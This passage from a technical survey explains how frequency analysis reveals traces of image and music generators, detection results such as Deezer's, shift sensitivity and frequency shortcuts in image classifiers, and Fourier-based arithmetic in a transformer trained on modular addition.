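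Zhang and colleagues also followed ADM through the last 100 of its 1,000 steps. The middle and high frequencies took shape mainly near the end, so errors in those steps carry over directly into the finished image. They attribute the errors to the training loss, which gives every noise level equal weight although the noise is hardest to predict when little of it remains. They infer this from the form of the loss, and retraining the model with a different loss would be a better test. Their main detection tests used a 2023 collection of images from generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the results may not apply to current systems.

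Different generators may leave their traces at different frequencies. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints*, saw stripes in the two-dimensional spectrum of ProGAN and isolated spots in that of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To test the idea on more generators, they subtracted the average log spectrum of real images from that of each generator. Call the results Δ_A and Δ_B for two generators. If the two patterns never overlap, then at every frequency

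|Δ_A − Δ_B| = |Δ_A| + |Δ_B|.

Across eight pairs of generators, the correlation between the two sides averaged 0.874 and ranged from 0.783 to 0.989. Wang and colleagues describe the separation as approximate, not as a universal law.

These correlations are weaker evidence of separate bands than they appear, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose generator B leaves the same pattern as generator A at half the strength. The left side is then 0.5·|Δ_A| and the right side is 1.5·|Δ_A|, so the correlation is 1 even though the patterns overlap completely. The highest value came from two deepfake tools, which could well have similar patterns. The stripes and spots are better evidence of separate bands, but only for those two generators.

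The broadest evidence on current systems comes from detectors. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026 and as many real images. They ran 15 published detectors with their original weights, and most were right about half the time, as random guessing would be. Three recognised at most 0.2 per cent of the generated images. The researchers then retrained the detectors on 12,660 images from the collection, which raised the accuracy of a 2020 design from 52.8 to 84.8 per cent. Current images therefore still differ measurably from real ones, but not in the ways the older detectors had learned.

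Ding and colleagues also built their own detector, which reached 88.5 per cent. The part that uses only the spectrum reached 70.6 per cent. That part first shrinks the 256-pixel input to 128 pixels, so the upper half of the frequency range along each axis disappears or folds into the lower half. It also averages the spectrum over broad rings and directions, which blurs narrow peaks. The 70.6 per cent therefore mostly reflects broad differences at low and middle frequencies and gives little information about the high-frequency tail or the peaks.

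### Too little and too much high-frequency energy

Some studies find that generated images have too little high-frequency energy, and others find too much. Part of the disagreement comes from differences between generators. In the experiments described earlier, transposed convolutions tended to add high-frequency energy, whereas interpolation and squared error tended to remove it. But a single generator can show both errors, depending on what researchers measure.

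A generator's spectrum can have narrow peaks even where its power is mostly lower than that of photographs. In a 256-pixel image, the ring of frequencies at 64 cycles contains about 400 entries. Suppose a generator has 30 per cent less power than photographs across this ring, except at four peaks that are 20 times as strong as their surroundings. The average over the ring is about 17 per cent below that of photographs, so a curve averaged over directions would show only a deficit. The four peaks would appear as bright points on a two-dimensional map.

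A generator can also have less high-frequency power than photographs even when its spectrum rises at the very end. Li and colleagues measured this rise, the spectral tail uplift, relative to the lowest point of the generator's own spectrum, not to photographs. If the power of photographs falls as 1/ρ², it is 1.23 at ρ = 0.9 and 1 at the highest frequency, ρ = 1. A generator with half the photographs' power at ρ = 0.9 has 0.62 there. If its spectrum then climbs by 38 per cent, as Li and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, it reaches 0.85 at ρ = 1 and stays below that of photographs throughout.

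The results also depend on which photographs a generator is compared with. Corvi and colleagues compared each generator only with its own training images. The real images usually had more energy at middle frequencies than the generated ones, but not always. Some generators closely matched the spectrum of FFHQ, a collection of resized face photographs. Resizing removes fine detail, so a generator that copied these faces perfectly would still seem to lack high frequencies next to photographs straight from a camera.

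### Second-order spectra of music

In music, the row of peaks that Afchar and colleagues derived is often hard to see because the music covers it. *MUSEBENCH* isolates the peaks by sending a single click through EnCodec. A click has a flat spectrum, so any ripple in the output's spectrum comes from the codec. Taking the Fourier transform of the spectrum made this ripple much clearer.

This works because a row of peaks 150 Hz apart is a repeating pattern along the frequency axis. The second transform gathers these many weak peaks into one strong peak at 1/150 of a second, or about 6.7 milliseconds, the duration of one step of EnCodec's code. However, a steady 150 Hz note has overtones at 300, 450 and 600 Hz, which also produce a peak at 6.7 milliseconds. Averaging over a longer passage, as Afchar and colleagues do, separates EnCodec's peak from the note's.

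### Drums, guitar, vocals and bass

Many producers combine generated parts with recorded ones. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* tests a detector on such mixtures. It takes 240 songs with a separate recording of each instrument, passes some of the instruments through EnCodec, and mixes them with the untouched ones. The detector is a convolutional network that recognises songs passed whole through EnCodec with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

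The detector reacted clearly to drums and guitar but only weakly to vocals and hardly at all to bass. The average spectra show a similar order. From about 2,500 Hz upwards, the curves for processed drums and guitar rise above those of the originals, while the two bass curves are nearly identical. Processed bass is probably hard to detect because most of its energy is at low frequencies, where the codec leaves little that the detector can use.

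The detector's score was also a poor measure of how much of the sound was processed. When processed instruments supplied less than half of a mixture's energy, the median score stayed near 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose to about 0.97 only when they supplied more than 90 per cent. A network of the same design, trained to estimate the processed share directly, was off by 0.076 on average.

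The processed parts were real recordings, not newly generated music, and the mixtures lacked the equalisation and compression that studios apply. The study also used only one codec at one bitrate. The ranking of the instruments could therefore differ for commercial generators.

### Tests by generator family

*MUSEBENCH* contains more than 361,000 tracks, including music from ten generators. It tests the published version of Deezer's method, which looks for the row of peaks, alongside ten other detectors. The method's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real and on generated music, was 97.6 per cent. It missed 5 per cent of generated tracks after a change in loudness, 6 per cent after equalisation, 12 per cent after MP3 compression and 94 per cent after changes to pitch or timing. A detector that depends on the positions of the peaks should behave this way, because equalisation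 and loudness changes alter only their heights.

*MUSEBENCH* also left one generator at a time out of the training set. Several networks that work on spectrograms still scored above 95 per cent on many of the omitted generators, while Deezer's method missed many tracks from some of them. *MUSEBENCH* suggests that the networks transfer well partly because MusicGen, MAGNeT and JASCO learned from the same music catalogues. MusicGen and MAGNeT also share EnCodec's decoder, so when one is left out, the training set still contains music made with its decoder. Success on either of them is therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle a new design.

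*ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) guards against a different overlap, in which re-encoded or trimmed copies of a song appear both in the data that sets a detector's threshold and in the data that tests it. Oh assigns each recording and its copies to one group, called a lineage, and never splits a group. Lineages are defined by recording, not by model, but Oh also reports results separately for each family of generators. The table gives the percentage of tracks that each of two detectors flagged as generated. The detectors are the public version of Deezer's detector and ArtifactNet, a network that examines the residue codecs leave in sound.

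| Source of the tracks | Deezer's public detector | ArtifactNet |
|---|---|---|
| AIME collection, nine groups of generated music | 33 | 93 |
| Suno | 97 | 90 |
| Udio | 88 | 65 |
| Real music, Free Music Archive | 2 | 4 |
| Real music, other web sources | 21 | 0 |

The low score on AIME resembles the linear detector's failure on Udio 32, and decoders with peaks at other frequencies could explain both. The false alarms on real music are harder to explain. Oh deliberately chose difficult web recordings, and the 21 per cent false-alarm rate comes from only a few dozen of them, so the true rate is uncertain. Still, a false-alarm rate measured on one collection of human music does not hold for all human music.

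### Matching the shape of the pattern after a speed change

Because a change of playback speed multiplies every frequency by the same factor, Dugelay and colleagues plot the spectrum on a logarithmic frequency axis, where

log(a·f) = log f + log a.

On a logarithmic frequency axis, changing a song's speed shifts the whole pattern sideways without altering its shape. The axis has 1,920 positions per octave, so playing a song 5 per cent faster moves every peak by about 135 positions. The detector slides one learned template along the axis and takes the best match. The position of that match also gives the factor by which the speed changed, with an average error of 0.0004 for songs from Suno v5.

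They tested the new detector on songs played at between 0.7 and 1.4 times their original speed. When the training set contained only unaltered songs, the new detector found about 58 per cent of the altered Suno v5 songs, while Afchar and colleagues' linear detector found fewer than 1 per cent. After training on altered songs, the new detector found about 98 per cent, with few false alarms. The linear detector also improved but remained far behind.

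The detector has more trouble with pitch shifting that keeps a song's length. After such shifts it still gave generated music higher scores than real music in most comparisons, but it found only about 16 per cent of the Suno v5 songs at its normal threshold. It also has to learn each generator's pattern separately, and the experiments covered only three generators.

Ignoring speed discards some information about the source. Suppose two decoders have the same strides, but one produces 48,000 samples a second and the other 44,100. Their peaks are 150 Hz and about 138 Hz apart, respectively. On the logarithmic axis the two sets of peaks have the same shape, so from their positions alone, the 44,100 decoder's output looks like the 48,000 decoder's output played at 92 per cent speed.

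### Deezer's use of detection

Deezer uses this kind of detection on its own catalogue. Manuel Moussallam, its head of research, says in TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* that the team began in 2022 with complicated AI methods and later found that plain signal processing could detect the artifacts of most generators. He dates the first version to September 2023, while the company has said in announcements that the tool has been in place since January 2025.

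Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the company's detection tool finds inaudible artifacts. These differ between generators, so the tool can also identify the model. Deezer received about 90,000 fully generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all uploads on the busiest days. It tags them for listeners, leaves them out of its recommendations, and plans to delete those used for streaming fraud or not played for six months. To reduce errors, it puts the tag on albums instead of single tracks. Deezer also licenses the tool to other companies, and Billboard uses it to identify generated songs in its charts.

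Deezer says the tool misses about 2 in 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones, but its announcement does not describe the test behind these figures. With 90,000 uploads of each kind a day, these rates mean about 180 misses and fewer than nine false alarms. Oh measured a 2 per cent false-alarm rate for the public detector on the Free Music Archive, which would mean 1,800 false alarms a day. The two rates do not contradict each other because, as Oh points out, the public detector is not the system Deezer runs.

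According to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer's researchers reported that their tool focuses on generators that produce waveforms and recognises only certain ones, so uploaders can get around it. In its 2026 announcement, Deezer claims progress on generators for which it has no examples. Moussallam told TechRadar that the tool measures how strong the markers are but cannot tell which part of a song they come from. A tag therefore doesn't show whether a person wrote the lyrics or played some of the instruments.

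Deezer has since extended the tool to listeners on other platforms, who can scan their playlists from about 20 services (Terroy, 2026, *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms*). In October, Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that more than 42 million generated tracks had been detected and announced that a setting to hide such music from searches would arrive by the end of the year.

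### Inferring the cause from outside

A pattern in the output of a closed model can have several causes, including the model's training data. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and can leave a faint grid with that spacing. Corvi and colleagues found this grid in images from two diffusion models, which had learned it from LSUN Bedroom, a collection of photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 75. The same two architectures produced no such grid when trained on ImageNet, where the grid was barely visible in the photographs.

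A pattern with a period of eight pixels can also come from a decoder that enlarges its code by a factor of eight, or from a company compressing its images before delivery. For an open model, researchers can inspect the decoder and the training set to choose between these explanations. The 2023 study lists the training data of DALL·E 2 and Nvidia's eDiff-I as unknown, so it remains unclear which explanation applies to them.

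The spacing of the peaks is also ambiguous in music. The template that Dugelay and colleagues' detector learned for Suno v5 has peaks near 8,000 and 11,200 Hz, among others. A row of peaks spaced 1,600, 800, 400 or 200 Hz apart would include both. The other peaks could narrow the choice, but the spacing would give at most the product of the strides, and only if transposed convolutions cause the peaks.

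If a service accepts uploads, an investigator can send it a click or a plain grey image and examine the output, as in the test of EnCodec. This rules out musical or visual content as an explanation, but the output still reflects all processing between upload and download, including any compression or filtering the company adds after the network.

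## Image classifiers tested with filtered and shifted pictures

A classifier doesn't produce pictures or sounds whose spectrum researchers could measure, so they study its use of frequencies by altering the pictures they give it. They move a picture by one pixel, remove part of its spectrum or add a single wave, and record whether the classifier's answer changes. "Frequency" here again means signal frequency. A weakness to these changes could come from the network's layers, its training pictures, or augmentation, which adds altered copies of those pictures to the training set.

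### Why the answer can depend on position

A classifier shrinks its input step by step with strided convolutions and pooling layers, which replace each small neighbourhood with one number, such as its largest value (max pooling). Both usually have a stride of two, so they can cause aliasing.

Aliased detail changes with the picture's position on the sampling grid. In an example from Zhang's *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), max pooling over pairs of values with a stride of 2 turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one position changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1.

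Many classifiers average over all positions at the end, which removes the effect of a shift if the shift only rearranges the values. In Zhang's example the shift also changes the values, so the averages are 0.5 and 1. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that shifts don't change the final average if every layer has a stride of one, or if the strides are larger but the signal stays below the new Nyquist limit. Otherwise only shifts by a multiple of the network's total stride are guaranteed to leave it unchanged. For InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they tested, that stride is 60, so only one shift in 3,600 (60 across times 60 down) is certain to leave the answer unchanged.

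### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They cut a random square from each picture, moved the square diagonally by one pixel, and checked whether the network's top answer changed. For three networks from the PyTorch library, it changed 6 to 7 per cent of the time. When they shrank each picture, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the answer changed 18 to 20 per cent of the time. The highest rate they tabulate is 29 per cent, for a ResNet50 from another library.

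Standard training uses randomly placed crops, so a network sees the same picture in many positions and could learn to ignore small shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that it does so only for pictures that resemble its training set. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers are shown in close-ups of the face. Azulay and Weiss measured how similar each test picture was to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most similar pictures, but it changed the label of the least similar nearly 30 per cent of the time. Strides make this sensitivity to shifts possible, and the training pictures largely determine which inputs it affects.

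A small network without downsampling, trained on CIFAR-10, gave the same answer for every shift of a picture. Its accuracy was about 80 per cent, the same as a similar network with downsampling. This design needs too much computation for large pictures.

### Blurring before downsampling

Zhang uses the textbook remedy of blurring the signal before discarding positions. Max pooling runs at every position, a fixed filter such as 1, 2, 1 smooths the result, and the layer then keeps every second value. The two versions of the example row become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other and have the same average.

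Zhang trained a new version of each of nine published ImageNet networks with the blur. Consistency is the percentage of pictures that receive the same label at two random positions. The table gives results for six of the networks with the filter 1, 4, 6, 4, 1.

| Network | Consistency without blur | With blur | Accuracy without blur | With blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.18 | 82.51 | 56.55 | 56.58 |
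| VGG16 | 88.52 | 90.19 | 71.59 | 72.33 |
| ResNet18 | 85.11 | 88.25 | 69.74 | 71.38 |
| ResNet50 | 89.20 | 91.31 | 76.16 | 77.04 |
| DenseNet121 | 88.81 | 90.39 | 74.43 | 75.03 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.50 | 87.79 | 71.88 | 72.50 |

Accuracy rose in all nine networks, which is surprising because blurring removes information. Consistency improved modestly. ResNet50 still gave different labels for 8.7 per cent of pictures, down from 10.8 per cent.

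A network could learn the blur, since the blur is only a filter. Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 by starting from the fixed blur and letting training adjust its weights. Accuracy held, but consistency fell from 98.4 to 97.3 per cent. The loss rewards correct labels and does little to preserve a filter that makes predictions more consistent.

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with their own method, and a one-pixel shift still changed about 15 per cent of the answers for shrunken pictures. They attribute this to the activation functions, which can create new high frequencies after the blur. Suppose a layer blurs a single spike with the filter 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeps every second value. The result is 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on the spike's position, and both add up to 8. If the next unit subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, the totals differ, at 0 and 1. Another possible reason is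 that Zhang left the first strided layer of the ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet models without a blur, to save computation.

### Newer networks and vision transformers

Most of these networks are now old, and many current vision systems use transformers trained on far more images. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested whether scale had solved the problem. They used realistic shifts, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side, as when a camera turns slightly. Many earlier tests used cyclic shifts, in which the lost column reappears at the opposite edge.

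The models included DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels; OpenCLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions; and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The last row is a convolutional network redesigned to suppress aliasing, in the spirit of StyleGAN3. The numbers are percentages for shifts of one pixel.

| Model | Accuracy | Same label, random shift | Same label, worst shift | Same nearest picture, random shift |
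|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 |
| Alias-free network | 74.9 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.5 |

The last column is for tasks such as image search, which use the network's internal description of a picture instead of a label. Shifman and Weiss used that description to find the most similar of 1,300 other pictures from the same class. This is a strict test, because two candidates may be almost equally similar and a tiny change can affect which one ranks first.

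DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L have similar accuracy and nearly the same consistency, so in this comparison it matters little whether a network is a transformer or a convolutional network. Both are more consistent than ResNet50, and the alias-free network is the most consistent of the four despite its lower accuracy. Its predictions never change under cyclic shifts but sometimes change under realistic ones. No layer design can guarantee the same prediction after a realistic shift, because the new column of pixels adds information.

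Shifman and Weiss also found a remedy that needs no retraining. Their method scores every possible crop of a picture and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. A picture shifted by one pixel usually still contains the same best crop. For DINOv2, the share of pictures that kept their nearest neighbour under the worst one-pixel shift rose from 62 to 95 per cent, while accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.4 per cent.

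Vision transformers have few downsampling layers, but the first downsamples heavily. It cuts the picture into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, point out that this is a convolution with a stride of 16. A picture 224 pixels wide can carry 112 cycles across its width, but a row of 14 patches can carry only 7. Each list can still keep the patch's fine detail, because it can be as long as the patch's own list of colour values, but the numbers encoding that detail change when the picture moves by a pixel. Attention, the position labels on the patches, normalisation and activation functions add to this sensitivity to shifts.

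Michaeli and Soudry replaced each of these parts. Their network takes several smaller steps instead of one stride of 16 and filters out high frequencies before each step. Its attention layers compare channels (the separate numbers in each patch's list) instead of positions. Each comparison multiplies two channels at every position and adds up the products. The sum stays the same if both channels shift together.

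The ordinary and alias-free versions had almost the same training recipe. After a cyclic shift of half a pixel, the larger ordinary network gave the same label for 89.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures, and the alias-free one did so for 99.4 per cent. Their accuracies were 82.0 and 81.8 per cent. In a smaller pair, the share of unchanged labels rose from 82.0 to 98.7 per cent. The aliasing layers are therefore a major cause of shift sensitivity. Replacing them reduces accuracy only slightly, but the new parts need more computation.

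### Fourier heat maps

Shift tests show that folded frequencies affect the answer, but not which frequencies the network relies on. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured that reliance with a Fourier heat map in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They added one wave to every test picture and recorded the error rate. They repeated this for every frequency and direction, always at the same strength, and plotted the error rates as a map with the lowest frequency in the centre. On ImageNet, the root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.07, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

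Networks with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. This may be partly because the photographs have little power at high frequencies, so a wave of fixed strength stands out more there.

Yin and colleagues then compared training methods on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture. One network trained on pictures with random noise at every pixel. Another used adversarial training, which makes small changes to the training pictures that are designed to fool the network. Both became much less sensitive to high frequencies and more sensitive to the very lowest. A third used AutoAugment, a varied mixture of transformations chosen by a search. The table gives the networks' percentage accuracy on pictures with common kinds of damage.

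| Damage | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 70 | 92 | 82 | 81 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Low contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average of 15 kinds | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

Fog and low contrast mostly alter low frequencies, while noise is more concentrated in high frequencies than photographs are, so the table matches the heat maps. Changing the augmentation moved the sensitivity from one frequency band to another, even though the layers stayed the same.

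The spectrum of the damage does not fully predict a network's accuracy, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog but different phases. The network's heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent.

Later training methods also change which frequency bands a model is sensitive to. *FastDINOv2* (2025) changes DINOv2's training so that the model learns from coarse image content first. Compared with standard DINOv2, errors fell for waves at low-to-middle and high frequencies but rose in part of the middle-to-high range.

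### Fine detail that people barely see

A network that is sensitive to a frequency band may use that band to recognise objects, or disturbances there may only disrupt its predictions. Researchers filter pictures to find out which is true. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits CIFAR-10 pictures into a part below 12 cycles per picture, which looks almost like the original, and a part above it, which looks nearly empty. The paper shows eight test pictures that a ResNet18 classified correctly from the original and from the high-frequency part, but wrongly from the low-frequency part.

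These eight pictures were selected, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is. In a broader test, the same study trained networks on only one of the two parts and tested them on ordinary pictures. With the split at 12 cycles, the network trained on low frequencies reached 75 per cent accuracy and the one trained on high frequencies reached 10 per cent, the same as guessing. Both had learned their training pictures almost perfectly.

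Yin and colleagues obtained a much better result with high frequencies. Their ImageNet networks exceeded 50 per cent accuracy when both the training and the test pictures contained only fine detail that people could hardly see. The two results are compatible because the test pictures differ. Fine detail carries information about the class, but a network trained only on fine detail handles the strong low frequencies of an ordinary photograph badly.

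Wang and colleagues also examined the order in which networks learn. After one pass through the data, a network trained on correct labels could classify about 40 per cent of its training pictures from frequencies below 4 cycles. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels showed no preference for low frequencies. The researchers conclude that networks learn coarse content first because it predicts the labels that people assign. The result is consistent with explanations that attribute this order to the data, although shuffling also removes every other rule that a network could learn easily.

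Training choices also changed how much networks relied on fine detail. Networks trained on blends of two pictures relied on it more, as did those with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals during training. Adversarially trained networks had smoother first-layer filters, which weaken high frequencies. Smoothing an ordinary network's filters by hand made it somewhat harder to fool, but the strongest smoothing cut its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 86 to 63 per cent.

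### Frequency shortcuts

A network may also rely on a few particular frequencies to recognise a class, which researchers call a frequency shortcut. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, searched for these shortcuts in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time and measured how much the loss rose. They then kept the 5 per cent of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most and deleted the rest from the test pictures.

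From these remnants, a ResNet18 still recognised 80 per cent of zebras, 80 per cent of Siamese cats and 54 per cent of container ships, but only 2 per cent of golden retrievers and no wagons. The network also called 19 per cent of the other pictures container ships when they were filtered with the container-ship frequencies, so part of its success on real ships may come from a general tendency to give this answer for such remnants.

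The researchers also built artificial data to test whether networks always learn low frequencies first. Each of four data sets had four classes, one of which contained frequencies from a single band. The network learned this class first in all four, even when the band was the highest. This supports the view that a classifier first learns whatever separates the classes most easily, regardless of frequency.

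Augmentation moved the shortcuts from one class to another. When the researchers replaced the textures of objects in the training pictures to emphasise shape, recognition of zebras from the remnants fell from 80 to 6 per cent. But recognition of Siamese cats rose to 98 per cent, and the network also labelled 55 per cent of the other pictures as Siamese cats. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture, weakened the zebra shortcut and strengthened the one for container ships.

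Shortcuts also carried over between architectures. A vision transformer trained on the same ten classes recognised 82 per cent of Siamese cats and 92 per cent of container ships from frequencies selected for a ResNet18. This suggests that the shortcuts come from the pictures, which both networks shared.

In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025), three of the same researchers, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a faster method that tests groups of frequencies together. They report shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. The strongest was for window screens. A ResNet18 recognised 66 per cent of them in complete pictures and 94 per cent when only about 5 per cent of the frequencies remained, so the other frequencies lowered its accuracy on this class.

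Shortcuts helped when the test pictures kept their textures and hurt when the pictures were cartoons, paintings or other artistic versions. CCT, a compact transformer, relied on shortcuts for the most classes. It still classified 58 per cent of damaged pictures correctly, against 49 per cent for a ResNet50 with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures, so relying on shortcuts does not by itself make a network fragile.

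The new search found strong shortcuts that the old one had missed. On the ten-class set, the network recognised 88 per cent of airliners and 90 per cent of oxen from the frequencies the new search selected, but only 8 and 2 per cent from those the older method selected. Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes selected different frequencies, although the filtered pictures contained similar stripes. A list of shortcut frequencies therefore depends on the search as well as the network, and is too unstable to identify a model.

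### Stability in current vision models

A frequency profile can describe a model only if it stays the same when the test pictures change. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) reports such stability for three vision transformers: CLIP (the design that OpenCLIP reproduces), DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled pictures. It measured the share of low, middle and high frequencies in the signals after each layer. Each model had nearly the same profile on six benchmarks, and the three profiles differed clearly from one another.

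The CLIP and DINOv2 models were both large transformers with patches of 14 pixels, so their profiles probably differ more because of training than because of their layers. *Beyond Compression* (2026) found another difference, in how much frequency information a linear readout could recover from each model's final representation of a picture. CLIP's last step hardly changed this amount. In DINOv2, the step that condenses all patches into one summary reduced it at every frequency, and most at low to middle ones.

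These profiles can change when a model's weights change. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined CLIP models that researchers had trained further to resist attacks. The first strided layer had come to pass low frequencies and weaken high ones, as in the adversarially trained networks of 2019. A company could therefore change a model's frequency sensitivity in an update without changing its architecture, just as changing the sampler can alter the spectrum of generated images.

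*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) found that in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, the wording of the prompt also changes which image frequencies the model uses, mostly through its attention to the middle of the range. The image encoder can still have the fixed profile that *HAFI-VLM* measured, because it does not receive the prompt. But a heat map of the whole system would need to be labeled with the prompt as well as the model version.

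## Frequency patterns inside trained networks

Researchers who have a network's weights can take the Fourier transform of the numbers inside it, as well as of its output, to see whether the pattern reveals how the network calculates. Most of this work concerns networks that do arithmetic, where "frequency" has a third meaning, separate from signal frequency and function frequency. Here it is the number of cycles, k, that a wave completes over the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is fixed. The wave has the value cos(2πka/p) at the number a and repeats after p numbers.

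Such waves suit addition modulo p, in which the count returns to 0 after p − 1. On a clock, where p is 12, three hours after 10 is 1. The networks below receive each number as an arbitrary symbol, so before training, 5 is no closer to 6 than to 90. Any wave over the numbers therefore comes from training.

### A network that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It had 512 ReLU units and four attention heads, which set how much weight each input symbol gets. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

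To find out what the network had learned, the researchers took the Fourier transform of its embeddings, the lists of numbers it stores for each input symbol, across the 113 symbols. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of these frequencies k, the network stores a number a as the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) on a circle, where w = 2πk/113.

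Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network can do with the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, 50 lies at an angle of 70.1 degrees, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940, and 80 lies at 328.1 degrees, with cosine 0.849 and sine −0.528. The cosine identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528, or about 0.79, and the sine identity gives about 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, the angle at which 17 lies on the same circle.

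At each frequency, the last layer gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 for the correct answer. One frequency is not enough to single out that answer. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because it is eight steps from the correct answer, 17, and eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn of 113. But the same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, 17 would score 5 in total and 25 only about 1.4.

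### Removing frequencies and measuring the loss

A periodic pattern could be a by-product that the network never uses. To test this, Nanda and colleagues computed the Fourier transform, over a and b, of the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs, set chosen components to zero and measured the loss, a method called ablation. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. A perfect network has a loss of 0, and one that gives all 113 answers the same probability has a loss of 4.73.

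Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five lowered the already tiny loss by 70 per cent. In a stricter test, removing the ten patterns that correspond to the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the activity of the 512 units raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

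They repeated the first experiment on four more networks, which differed from the original only in their random seeds.

| Run | Frequencies used | Loss of the intact network | Loss without these frequencies | Loss with only these frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
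| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

All five networks therefore needed their own few frequencies and little else. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports the same for small transformers trained on modular addition and subtraction, where five Fourier components were both necessary and sufficient to preserve the solution. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found a similar structure in a network that has no attention and reads its input one symbol at a time, and confirmed it by intervening on the weights.

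Nanda and colleagues applied the same deletions to earlier versions of the network, keeping only the five final frequencies. The loss measured this way began to fall well before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. The wave-based method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

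### Why each run uses different frequencies

The frequencies vary because all of them suit the task equally well. If we relabel every number by multiplying it by 3 modulo 113, the addition table remains correct, because a + b = c implies 3a + 3b = 3c. But a wave of frequency 14 over the new labels is a wave of frequency 42 over the old ones. Since 113 is prime, a suitable multiplier turns any of the 56 frequencies into any other. The architecture also treats the 113 symbols alike, so the frequencies a network uses must depend on its random starting weights, and possibly on the random choice of training pairs.

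Music decoders have no such symmetry, because their strides single out certain frequencies. This is why the peaks stayed in the same places in all four retrained audio autoencoders, while five retrained adding networks produced five different sets of frequencies. The adding networks' sets are useless for recognising an architecture, but they might identify a single training run. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, so two independent runs would rarely produce the same set. Checking this would require the weights or the network's scores for all pairs of inputs.

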